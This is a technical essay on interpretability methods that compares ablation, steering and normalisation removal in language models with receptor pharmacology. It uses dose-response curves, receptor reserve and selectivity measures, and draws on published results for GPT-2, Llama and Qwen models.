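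Ketamine's effects are also broad because the drug acts on more than one kind of receptor. *S-Ketamine's Effect Changes the Cortical Electrophysiological Activity Related to Semantic Affective Dimension* lists interactions with serotonin, opioid and dopamine receptors. Pharmacologists often use "off-target" only for such interactions, but for networks the term covers any change in a behaviour that the intervention was not meant to alter. By the network definition, many of ketamine's off-target effects come from the NMDA receptor itself, so a drug that bound only to that receptor would still have them.

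Which effects are unwanted depends on why the drug is given. Doctors now also use low doses of ketamine to treat depression, and in that case the changes in perception are side effects. *A continuum hypothesis of psychotomimetic rapid antidepressants* reports that these changes generally pass within hours, whereas the benefit peaks about a day after treatment and declines over the following week.

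### Competition for a receptor

For competitive antagonists, a simple equation gives the share of receptors that an agonist occupies. Gaddum derived it in 1937, and *The physiological and biochemical basis of potency thresholds* gives it in this form:

occupancy = a / (1 + a + b)

Here a is the agonist's concentration divided by its binding constant, the concentration at which it would occupy half of the receptors without a competitor. Similarly, b is the antagonist's concentration divided by its own binding constant. At equilibrium, the numbers of receptors that are empty, hold the agonist and hold the antagonist are in the ratio 1 : a : b, and the equation gives the agonist's share of the total.

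| Agonist, a | Antagonist, b | Share of receptors with agonist |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.09 |

With a = 10, adding antagonist at b = 9 lowers the agonist's occupancy from 0.91 to 0.50. Raising a to 100 restores it to 0.91. In general, restoring the original occupancy takes 1 + b times as much agonist, here ten times. Pharmacologists call this factor the dose ratio and use it to measure how tightly an antagonist binds, as in *Predicting compounds that interact with the 2 known agonist-induced conformations*. They measure how far the antagonist shifts the agonist's curve, which gives the dose ratio, and calculate the binding constant from it. If they do this at several antagonist concentrations, they can also check whether the dose ratio minus one rises in proportion to the concentration, as it should for a competitive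 antagonist.

The last two rows of the table show why one dose of an antagonist can affect circuits unequally. The same concentration removes 45% of the natural ligand's occupancy where that ligand is plentiful (a = 10) and 82% where it is scarce (a = 1). How broadly the antagonist acts therefore depends on local conditions in each circuit as well as on where the receptors are.

Gaddum's equation doesn't describe ketamine, because ketamine doesn't compete with glutamate for the same binding site. *The emergence of new antidepressants for clinical use* explains that ketamine binds inside the channel and blocks it much as magnesium ions do. Extra glutamate can't displace ketamine and may even help it enter, since ketamine blocks channels that are open.

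### Receptor reserve

Cells amplify the signal from their receptors, so an agonist may produce nearly its full effect by occupying only a small fraction of the receptors. The remaining receptors are called the receptor reserve.

The operational model of agonism, which Black and Leff introduced in 1983, explains how this works. Randáková, Nelic and Jakubík (2023), in *A critical re-evaluation of the slope factor of the operational model*, derive it in two steps. The agonist binds to a share of the receptors, as in Gaddum's equation with b = 0. The response then rises with the number of occupied receptors, steeply at first and more slowly as it approaches the most that the tissue can do. Combining the two steps gives

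response = aτ / ( a(τ + 1) + 1 ), with τ = R / K

The response is a fraction of the tissue's maximum, and R is the total number of receptors. K is the number of occupied receptors that produces half that maximum. A large τ means the tissue has many more receptors than it needs for a strong response. When the agonist is so concentrated that it occupies every receptor, the formula simplifies to τ/(τ + 1).

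An irreversible antagonist reduces R but does not change K. If τ is 20 and the antagonist destroys 75% of the receptors, τ falls to 5, but the maximum response falls only from 0.95 to 0.83.

| Receptors left | τ | Maximum response | Response at a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The last column shows the response to a weak signal, when the agonist occupies only about 5% of the available receptors. Losing 75% of the receptors reduces this response by more than half, so the reserve protects strong signals much better than weak ones.

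In the model, no receptor is completely spare, because each one lost lowers the maximum, τ/(τ + 1). But the drop can be too small to detect. With τ = 200, destroying half of the receptors lowers the maximum only from 0.995 to 0.990.

Reserve also depends on the agonist, because K is smaller for an agonist that activates the receptor more effectively. Suppose a weak agonist has a τ of 1 in the same tissue. Destroying 75% of the receptors lowers its maximum response from 0.50 to 0.20, a loss of 60%, compared with about 12% for the strong agonist. *A Receptor Model With Binding Affinity, Activation Efficacy, and Signal Amplification Parameters* discusses an example from the guinea-pig intestine. When experimenters inactivated its muscarinic receptors with phenoxybenzamine, agonists that had produced the full contraction could produce only part of it, and the order of their apparent potencies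 changed.

To measure receptor reserve, researchers plot the response against agonist concentration before and after inactivating some of the receptors. In *Methodical Challenges and a Possible Resolution in the Assessment of Receptor Reserve*, Zsuga, Erdei and colleagues (2017) express the reserve as the percentage of the maximum response minus the percentage of receptors occupied. In their earlier experiments on guinea-pig heart tissue, the reserve for three adenosine-like drugs peaked at 80–92%, when the response was 90–96% of its maximum. Fewer than a fifth of the receptors were therefore enough for a nearly full response.

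The drugs used in such measurements can interfere with one another. Adenosine breaks down quickly, so Zsuga and colleagues had added a drug that slows its removal. Their simulations reproduced the measured curves once they assumed that the irreversible antagonist slightly weakened this drug. The interference distorted the responses at low and medium concentrations but hardly affected the maximum response, from which they had estimated the reserve.

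Randáková and colleagues point out that a single curve can't determine all of the operational model's parameters, because different combinations fit equally well. The basic model also allows only one shape of curve, and many real curves are steeper or flatter. Black and Leff dealt with this by raising τ to a power, but that changes the estimated strength of an agonist along with the steepness. With a power of 2, an agonist with τ = 0.1 produces about 1% of the maximum instead of about 9%. Randáková and colleagues prefer a version in which changing the steepness doesn't change the maximum.

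### Dose-response curves in networks

Most ablation experiments test a single dose, complete removal. To test smaller doses, a researcher can replace only part of a component's output:

a(x) → (1 − α)·a(x) + α·r

Here r is the replacement value, such as zero or the component's average output. The network is intact at α = 0 and the ablation is complete at α = 1. The choice of r still matters at partial doses. The toy MLP's output is (4, 3, 1) and its average output is (2, 3, 2), so half a dose of zero ablation gives (2, 1.5, 0.5) and half a dose of mean ablation gives (3, 3, 1.5).

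A plot of the damage against α is a dose-response curve. Pharmacologists often describe such curves with the Hill equation, which carries over as

E(α) = E_max · αⁿ / ( αⁿ + α₅₀ⁿ )

E_max is the largest possible effect, α₅₀ is the dose that produces half of it, and n sets the steepness of the curve. Going from 10% to 90% of the largest effect takes an 81-fold increase in dose when n = 1 and a threefold increase when n = 4. A gradual curve suggests that the output declines along with the component's signal. A steep curve suggests a threshold, as in Llama-3.2-1B, which kept working after losing any three of its four critical neurons but collapsed after losing all four.

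Ablation cannot go beyond α = 1, so an experiment may never reach E_max. If n is 1 and α₅₀ is 0.5, removing the component completely produces only two thirds of E_max, and the remaining third is an extrapolation that ablating that component cannot test.

To test for an analogue of receptor reserve, a researcher could ablate an increasing share of a group of components and record how large the share must be before performance falls. Following the operational model, the researcher could also repeat the test with weaker cues, such as prompts in which fewer examples point to the answer. Backup components might compensate fully when the cues are strong but much less when they are weak, in which case an easy benchmark would miss the damage.

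### The selectivity of an intervention

Researchers need to measure unwanted effects as well as plot a curve for the wanted one, because the same doses may harm other abilities. The therapeutic window is pharmacologists' term for the range of doses that produce the wanted effect without serious unwanted ones. For example, a researcher might add a direction to the residual stream to improve a model's subject-verb agreement, and also measure perplexity on ordinary text.

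| Strength | Agreement accuracy | Perplexity | Points gained per unit of perplexity | Points gained per unit of log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1% | 18.4 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 18.5 | 9 | 166 |
| 1 | 65.4% | 18.7 | 11 | 204 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 19.1 | 10 | 190 |
| 5 | 71.8% | 21.3 | 3.3 | 66 |
| 10 | 71.9% | 26.7 | 1.2 | 26 |
| 20 | 68.1% | 41.2 | 0.3 | 7 |

Accuracy stops improving at a strength of about 5, but perplexity keeps rising. Someone who tested only a strength of 20 would find a modest gain and severe damage, and might conclude that the direction is useless. At a strength of 2, the direction gives a larger gain and raises perplexity by only 4%.

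A selectivity index summarises this comparison by dividing the wanted effect by the unwanted one. At a strength of 2, the index is 7.1 points of accuracy divided by 0.7 units of perplexity, or about 10. By a rule of thumb from drug development, a drug with an index below 10 isn't selective, and one with an index above 100 is acceptable. The direction would therefore be borderline non-selective.

But this number depends on the units. Log-perplexity is an equally reasonable measure of the same damage, and it rises by only 0.037. The index is then about 190, which would count as acceptable. If accuracy is written as a fraction instead of a percentage, the two index values become 0.1 and 1.9. None of these changes affects the model or the intervention, so thresholds of 10 and 100 mean nothing for such an index.

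Pharmacologists avoid this problem by dividing the dose that produces a specified unwanted effect by the dose that produces a specified wanted effect. In the example, the wanted effect might be half of the largest gain in accuracy, which takes a strength of about 1.4 if we draw straight lines between the measured points. The unwanted effect might be a 10% rise in perplexity, which takes a strength of about 3.6. The ratio is about 2.5, a narrow margin. Using log-perplexity gives nearly the same ratio, because a 10% rise in perplexity is the same event on either scale, and only the lines between the measured points differ slightly.

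The ratio still depends on which effects the researcher specifies. It falls to about 1.6 if a 5% rise in perplexity counts as unacceptable, and is about 7.5 if only a 50% rise does, so it makes sense to set these limits before running the experiment. The ratio also depends on how dose is measured. Some researchers measure an intervention by its energy, the square of its size, which changes a ratio of 2.5 to about 6. Comparisons between interventions therefore need a common definition of dose.

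The choice of which unwanted effect to measure can matter more than the calculation. An intervention on subject-verb agreement will probably look selective if the only other test is multiplication. Another task that requires keeping track of grammatical roles would be a more demanding comparison. Intervening on random components or directions at the same doses would again serve as a control.

### Doses and off-target changes in a steering experiment

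In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) applied several of these measures to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding directions to its activations. Each intervention acted on at most eight sites, such as attention heads. Zhang fitted a strength for each site, then multiplied all the strengths by a common dose γ. Setting γ to 0 leaves the model intact, 1 gives the fitted dose, and a negative value reverses the intervention.

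The dose experiments tested Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions in the humanities and STEM, and Qwen3-1.7B on refusing harmful requests. For the multiple-choice questions, Zhang swapped the correct option with a wrong one and tried to restore the model's preference for the original letter. Zhang calculated the directions from the difference between a model's activations on the two versions of a prompt, using either each test pair or an average over training pairs. Using the test pair requires activations from the version whose behaviour the intervention is meant to reproduce, so only the average shows what a fixed intervention would do with a new prompt.

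Zhang tested ten doses from −1 to 2, with three methods of choosing sites and eight runs for each. A curve counted as steadily rising if the rank correlation between dose and effect was at least 0.95, and steadily falling if it was −0.95 or lower. A run counted as reaching its target if the intervention at γ = 1 reduced the distance between the model's behaviour and the intended behaviour by at least 60%.

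| Task | Directions from | Steadily rising | Steadily falling | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | Test pairs | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Humanities | Training average | 14 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| STEM | Test pairs | 15 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| STEM | Training average | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Refusal | Test pairs | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
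| Refusal | Training average | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The interventions that never reached their targets had the smoothest dose-response curves. Rank correlation measures only whether the effect keeps moving in one direction as the dose increases, so a tiny effect can score a perfect 1. An effective intervention can fail the test if its effect levels off and dips slightly at high doses. A dose-response curve is therefore informative only when the size of the effect is also known.

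With average directions, half of the STEM curves moved steadily in the wrong direction, possibly because swapping options A and C changes the activations differently from swapping B and D, so the average over many questions is of little use for any one of them.

Intervention strengths fitted to one set of questions also transferred poorly to new ones. In a separate test on whole attention and MLP modules, Zhang kept the chosen sites but refitted the strengths to the new questions' targets, and the intervention recovered about 99% of the intended change. With everything fixed in advance, it recovered about 2%. Random sites with refitted strengths recovered about 75% on average, though runs differed widely. Much of the success therefore came from refitting rather than from the choice of sites.

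To measure off-target changes, Zhang applied the interventions to 32 other multiple-choice questions, with γ = 1, and calculated the KL divergence from the intact model. The limit on the average divergence was 0.001. For a model that gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, this corresponds to a shift to about 0.52 and 0.48. The table also includes steering the sentiment of GPT-2 small.

| Task | Average KL divergence, range over three methods | Runs within the limit |
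|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 0.110–0.497 | 0 of 24 |
| STEM | 0.119–0.582 | 0 of 24 |
| Sentiment | 0.006–0.012 | 0 of 24 |
| Refusal | 0.001–0.009 | 4 of 24 |

These figures are weak evidence about how the multiple-choice interventions affect unrelated abilities. The 32 questions were of the same type Zhang was trying to influence, and the directions came from swapping the options in those same questions, so a large change in the answers is close to what the intervention was designed to produce. The sentiment and refusal results are better evidence of off-target changes, because multiple-choice questions have little to do with sentiment or refusal. None of the multiple-choice or refusal interventions included the penalty for off-target changes that Zhang's framework allows, so the results don't show how well that penalty would work.

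All four runs within the limit used Driver-OMP to choose sites. Its average divergence on the refusal task was about an eighth of the other two methods', but with average directions it removed only about 7% of the distance to the target, compared with 20% and 22% for the others. A fair comparison has to allow for this difference in effective dose.

KL divergence can't be negative and is zero when nothing changes, so for small interventions it grows roughly with the square of the dose. Zhang therefore defines an additional selectivity ratio, which divides the size of the wanted change by the square root of the divergence. At small doses, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to the dose, so the ratio stays roughly constant. A rough calculation from the published averages gives ratios of 2.2 for Driver-OMP and 2.1 and 2.5 for the other methods. Driver-OMP's apparent advantage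 in protecting other behaviour is thus about what a weaker dose would produce.

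## Where the comparison with receptor blockade holds and fails

Written out as an argument, the comparison between ablation and receptor blockade has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many brain circuits depend on the same type of receptor.
2. Blocking that type of receptor impairs many functions.
3. Many of a network's abilities depend on the same component.
4. Ablating that component should therefore impair many abilities, in a similar way.

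The first two premises are sound for the NMDA receptor, although ketamine spared immediate recall at a dose that impaired delayed recall. The third premise is true of only some components. All of Llama-7B's abilities depend on its super weight, but the neurons that Han and colleagues selected mostly matter to one domain. An ability can also depend on a component in the intact network yet survive that component's removal, as when backup heads take over after the name movers in GPT-2 small are removed.

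If nothing else can do the component's work, the third premise alone implies that many abilities will suffer, so the argument doesn't need the comparison with a drug. Widespread damage is also poor evidence that the component resembles a receptor. Disturbing any one of 1,560 transistors in the MOS 6502 processor stopped all three games, but a transistor isn't much like a receptor. The argument needs the analogy only to support the words "in a similar way", and whether they are justified depends on how each kind of block works.

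### One type of receptor, many sites

A drug that blocks one type of receptor acts throughout the brain, whereas deleting a neuron or an attention head removes everything in a single place, which is closer to a small lesion. Even removing a super weight is a local change, and it affects the whole network only through the parts downstream.

Altering one kind of operation in every layer would be a closer match to a drug. Activation functions and normalisation are better candidates for this than attention heads, because they take nearly the same form throughout the network. Attention heads all do the same type of calculation, but each has its own weights, and blocking all of them would stop any information from moving between tokens.

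Kim, Kwon and colleagues point out in *Transformer needs NMDA receptor nonlinearity for long-term memory* that a transformer's activation function resembles the response of the NMDA receptor. Altering the function to mimic how magnesium ions block the receptor disrupted the formation of long-term memory in a navigation task. But because the experiment concerns how memories form, it isn't clearly comparable to ablating part of a trained network.

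A drug may also fail to reach its receptor, whereas an ablation always reaches its target, according to the page on pharmacological standards at Mechanistic Validity, the website that hosts *The Neuroscience Lens*. The body may break the drug down, proteins in the blood may bind it, or the blood–brain barrier may keep it out. The difficulty with ablation is to avoid disturbing anything else in the network.

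### Removing normalisation from every layer

Normalisation is the best test of the "one operation, many sites" version of the argument. GPT-2 small has 25 normalisers, two in each of its 12 layers and one before the unembedding. Each one's divisor is the standard deviation of the stream's entries at a token. To remove a normaliser, researchers replace that divisor with a constant, typically its average over many tokens. The network still rescales the stream, but by the same factor for every input, so this is in effect mean ablation of one number per token.

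In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), Heimersheim removed all the normalisers in GPT-2 small at once. The loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, and further training didn't repair it. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8, so a loss above 20 means that the model, on average, gave the correct token far less probability than a uniform guess would.

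The result was very different when he removed the normalisers a few at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. The loss sometimes jumped to about 20 but came back down, and it ended at 3.000, compared with 2.966 for an identical model fine-tuned with its normalisers in place. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

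Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed the normalisers together but gradually. Each normaliser's output became a mixture,

g · (normalised stream) + (1 − g) · (stream times a fixed scaling)

and one value of g, which fell from 1 to 0 during training, applied to every normaliser they were removing. This is closer to a slowly rising dose of a drug, because every site gets the same dose at the same time. The table gives the final loss on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages that both groups used for fine-tuning.

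| Model | Normalisers kept | All removed one by one | All but the last faded out together | All faded out together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

A finished network can depend completely on an operation that it could learn to work almost entirely without. Immediate removal fits the argument from receptor blockade very well, since one operation fails everywhere and every ability is lost. But the later recovery suggests that most of the damage came from off-distribution activations, because the other weights had adapted to normalised inputs.

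The first token probably contributes a lot to the damage. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium the stream at this token reaches a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times its length at other tokens. A normaliser scales the stream to the same length at every token. Replacing it with a constant scaling factor suited to a length of 400 would leave the first token nine times too large for the layers that follow. After the model was retrained without normalisers, the first token's length stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that used it as an attention sink fell only from 55% to 45%, so sinks don't depend on its length alone.

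One of Heimersheim's own training runs also suggests that the number of sites blocked at once isn't decisive. He froze all 24 normalisers inside the layers at the same step, but kept a separate constant for the first token for another 150 steps and the final normaliser for another 250. The loss recovered to 3.130, worse than in his more gradual runs but far from collapse. Baroni and colleagues likewise mention runs where they could remove the normalisers before the MLPs, or before the heads' queries and keys, from all layers at once. The normalisers before the values were the only ones they always had to remove one at a time.

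Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning did not close the small remaining gap in loss, and their models were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Part of the reason is that a few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP had stopped working. These neurons add length to the stream but shift all the logits about equally, which by itself leaves the probabilities unchanged. The final normaliser then divides by the greater length, which shrinks the differences between the logits. When a constant replaced that division, ablating these neurons no longer affected the loss. The intervention therefore destroyed every ability at first but left a fairly specific deficit once the model had adapted.

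Adaptation also depended on the training text. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the one-by-one version of GPT-2 XL had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, but a very small number of sequences raised its average loss to 130. A model can thus seem to have recovered and still fail badly on unusual inputs.

Unlike the others, the final normaliser also prevents the length of the last stream vector from affecting the output. Without it, doubling the vector doubles the logits. If they go from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0), the probability of the first token rises from 0.67 to 0.87. Kanavalau and colleagues show that training without the normaliser keeps lengthening the vector whenever the right token is already ahead, because greater confidence lowers the loss. They had to add a penalty to hold the length steady. Normalisation can therefore have different functions at different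 sites, as NMDA receptors do on excitatory and inhibitory neurons, which supports the analogy.

These results come from GPT-2, released in 2019, and from models of up to 30 million parameters that Kanavalau and colleagues trained from scratch. These results do not cover the extreme activations of larger modern models. Normalisation may be harder to remove from a model like Llama-7B, whose later layers depend on an enormous activation at one position.

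### What plays the part of the natural ligand

A receptor responds to a ligand, and the closest equivalent for an MLP neuron is the pattern in the residual stream that activates it. A competitive antagonist has no effect where the natural ligand is absent, because there is no activation to prevent. Similarly, zero ablation has no effect on a neuron whose activation is already zero. In the toy MLP, the first neuron has an activation of 2 on input x and 0 on input x*, so zeroing it changes the result only for x.

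Mean ablation acts much like a weak agonist. It sets the neuron to 1 on both inputs, which weakens its response to x and creates a response to x*. A weak agonist reduces the effect of a strong agonist by taking its place on the receptor, but it also activates the receptor somewhat when no other agonist is present. Zero ablation therefore imitates an antagonist better for neurons that are normally silent, although mean ablation is often the better choice for other purposes.

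Other components have no clear equivalent of a ligand. The super activation is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't respond to a signal that is sometimes absent. A normaliser acts on whatever vector it receives. For these components, zero isn't a resting state, so zeroing them can produce off-distribution activations.

Mechanistic Validity suggests a further parallel between a drug that binds to a receptor without activating it and a component that is very active during a task without influencing the answer. This is a useful warning against judging a component by its activity, but the parallel is loose. Such a drug still has an effect because it keeps the natural ligand out, whereas the component doesn't keep anything out.

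### Overcoming the block with a stronger signal

More agonist can overcome a competitive antagonist, but stronger input to a neuron cannot overcome zero ablation, which fixes the neuron's output at zero. In this respect zero ablation resembles an irreversible antagonist. A stronger prompt may still restore the behaviour, but only through other components.

Subtracting a fixed vector from the stream is different, because the network can still respond to its input. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested how such a change interacts with examples in the prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of a way of answering yes-or-no questions, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same way. They also added or subtracted a steering vector, the difference between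 the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. In slightly different notation, they modelled the result as

log-odds of the behaviour = s·m + c + g·Nᵖ

Here N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength, which is negative when the vector is subtracted. The constants s, c, g and p are fitted to the data. With p below 1, each additional example has less effect than the one before.

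If s = 2, c = −4, g = 1 and p = 0.5, the behaviour reaches even odds when √N = 4 − 2m.

| Steering strength, m | Examples needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| −1 | 36 |
| −2 | 64 |

Gaddum's equation has the same structure. It gives the odds that a receptor holds the agonist as a / (1 + b), so

log-odds of occupancy = ln a − ln(1 + b)

In both equations the intervention subtracts a constant from the log-odds, and a stronger signal can make up for it, but the equations differ in how much stronger the signal must be. An antagonist at b = 9 requires ten times as much agonist, whatever the starting concentration. In the invented network, steering at −1 requires 2.25 times as many examples when c is −4, but nine times as many when c is −1 (9 instead of 1).

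Bigelow and colleagues accurately predicted the probabilities at steering strengths they had left out when fitting the constants, with an average correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual values. With many examples in the prompt, the behaviour was close to its ceiling at every strength in the range they modelled, just as a competitive antagonist leaves the maximum response unchanged. They found a similar pattern in a task where the model had to learn new meanings for the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

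Bigelow and colleagues don't compare steering with antagonists, and the comparison has limits. Very strong steering pushed the model outside the range where the equation works. Steering usually had an effect in only one or a few layers, and in another model, Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. The results also don't show that the examples and the vector compete for the same place, the way an agonist and an antagonist compete for a binding site. The examples might restore the behaviour through components that the vector didn't act on.

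### Weakening many parts or deleting a few

A moderate dose of a drug blocks some of the receptors on many cells, whereas ablation usually removes a few parts of a network completely and leaves the rest intact. The two can have different effects even when the average loss of signal is the same.

In *Built to Last*, Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2018) compared partial injury with deletion in a computer model of a moth's sense of smell, calibrated to recordings from live moths. The partial injury imitated swollen axons, a common result of head trauma. Of the injured neurons, 35% fell silent, 35% lost half their firing rate, 15% lost about 30% of their signal to filtering, and 15% were unaffected. On average, the injured neurons transmitted 43% of their signal, so injuring 35 neurons in every 100 should do about as much harm as deleting 20.

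They tested this prediction at two stages. The moth has about 30,000 receptor neurons in its antennae, or about 500 for each of 60 processing units. Each unit sends its signal on through only about five projection neurons. For the receptor neurons, partial injury and deletion compared as predicted, but this result was partly built into the simulation because it represented each group of 500 neurons by a single average and converted partial injury into an equivalent amount of deletion before applying it.

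The projection neurons are a better test because the model simulated them individually. For these neurons, the harm from deletion relative to partial injury was only about half what the calculation predicted. Delahunt and colleagues suggest that partial injury distorts the signal more widely because it reaches more neurons.

Suppose two neurons each send a signal of 1 to a third. Deleting one signal or halving both reduces the total from 2 to 1.

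| What the third neuron needs in order to fire | One signal deleted: (1, 0) | Both halved: (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one signal above 0.6 | Fires | Silent |
| Both signals above 0.4 | Silent | Fires |
| A total of at least 1 | Fires | Fires |

Removing one of two signals can do more or less harm than halving both, depending on the neurons downstream, so no general rule converts one kind of damage into the other. A partial receptor blockade is more like halving both signals. Ablating 20% of a network's heads is therefore a poor substitute for weakening all of them by 20%. An experimenter can imitate a drug more closely by scaling down every component of one kind by the same factor, as Kanavalau and colleagues did when they gradually removed the normalisers.

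The effects of widespread damage can also partly cancel out. When Delahunt and colleagues added inhibitory neurons alongside the excitatory projection neurons in a simulated moth and injured both, the loss of inhibition offset some of the loss of excitation. Without inhibitory neurons, the moth could fully recover its response through training after about 8% of the neurons were injured. With seven inhibitory neurons for every five excitatory ones, it could recover after about 30% were injured. But so many inhibitory neurons also made the odour signal much harder to tell from background activity, and real moths have only about one for every five excitatory neurons. A drug whose receptor is on both kinds of cell could have the same offsetting effect, but deleting a single neuron cannot.

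### Spare receptors and backup components

Mechanistic Validity compares backup components to a receptor reserve, since both can make a blocked part look less important than it is. The site therefore recommends also running the suspected components with everything else ablated.

The four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B are probably the closest match to receptor reserve. The model kept working as long as any one of them remained, and collapsed when all four were removed. Similarly, a tissue with a large reserve keeps nearly its full maximum response until it has lost most of its receptors. The match would be even closer if the four neurons do the same thing, but the ablations alone don't establish that.

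The backup heads in GPT-2 small are less like spare receptors, which are copies of the blocked ones and already respond to the same ligand in the same cell. Each backup head has its own weights and becomes important only when the name movers are missing. Black and Leff's model doesn't include parts that start to matter after others fail, or parts that were opposing the lost one. A researcher who fitted their equation to such a network might get a smooth curve and still misunderstand why the behaviour survived.

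### Adaptation over time

According to *The Neuroscience Lens*, a lesioned brain cannot adapt, so its deficit is permanent. A network might be able to adjust, but researchers test it immediately after the ablation, before it has had a chance to do so.

Brains can adapt to both damage and drugs. Many people regain some of their speech in the months after a stroke. People who take opioids regularly often develop tolerance, so the same dose has less effect. Even one dose of ketamine has effects that outlast the receptor blockade, since its benefit in depression peaks about a day later.

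The moth simulation shows one way recovery could work. After the injury, Delahunt and colleagues exposed the model to an odour five times, along with a chemical reward signal. The reward signal temporarily made the damaged neurons fire more, and this strengthened their connections to the neurons downstream. The injured neurons did not recover, but their weaker signals now had a larger effect. On average, the final response returned to normal after injuries of up to 25% of the receptor neurons or 8% of the projection neurons.

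At those limits, the injury had reduced the response to about 70% of normal. Training could raise a response to at most about 1.4 to 1.5 times its previous level, which is roughly enough to bring it from 70% back to normal (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). The recovery was therefore ordinary learning that happened to offset the loss, and it was incomplete when the loss was larger than learning could offset.

Fine-tuning a network after an ablation also leaves the damage in place and adjusts the parts around it. But fine-tuning can change every weight, and it uses an explicit measure of error on a large amount of text, while the moth model could strengthen only certain connections between neurons that were active together. A network's recovery after fine-tuning therefore shows that training can find a solution without the lost part, but not that a brain could find a similar one.

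The comparison works better if the time scales match. A single drug dose or a fresh lesion corresponds to ablation without further training, where the only compensation is self-repair within the forward pass. Long-term treatment or an old lesion corresponds to ablation followed by fine-tuning. A stroke patient's deficit may shrink over months, and a network's may shrink with retraining, as with the normalisers. *The Neuroscience Lens* is therefore right to warn that immediate damage doesn't prove a component irreplaceable, even though its claim about brains is wrong.

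Stopping a drug after long use can cause withdrawal, because the body has adapted to its presence. A researcher could test for a similar effect in a network by fine-tuning it with one component ablated until its scores recover, then restoring the component. If the scores fell again, that would mean the network had come to depend on the component's absence.

### Verdicts

In the table, "analysis" marks a verdict that goes beyond what the cited works themselves conclude.

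| Point of comparison | Verdict | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared part | Holds for some components | Some components serve many abilities, but others mainly serve one domain | Analysis |
| One type at many sites | Fails for a single weight, neuron or head; holds better for one operation in every layer | A drug acts wherever its receptor occurs, while most ablations act in one place | Analysis, using results from Baroni and colleagues and Kanavalau and colleagues |
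| Reaching the target | Fails | The body can stop a drug on its way, while an ablation always arrives | Mechanistic Validity |
| Natural ligand | Holds for neurons that are normally silent | Zeroing them matters only when something would have activated them; constant signals and normalisers have no clear ligand | Analysis |
| Surmountability | Fails for fixed outputs; holds for some subtracted vectors | More examples can offset a subtracted vector, but no input changes a fixed output | Analysis, using results from Bigelow and colleagues |
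| Partial effect | Fails for complete removal of a few parts | Weakening many parts can do more or less harm than deleting a few | Delahunt and colleagues for nerve injury; analysis for drugs |
| Reserve | Holds in part | Both can hide a loss, but backup components aren't copies of the lost ones | Mechanistic Validity for the likeness; analysis for the difference |
| Adaptation over time | Holds if the time scales match | Brains and networks can both adjust, but most ablation studies allow no retraining | Analysis, against the claim in *The Neuroscience Lens* |
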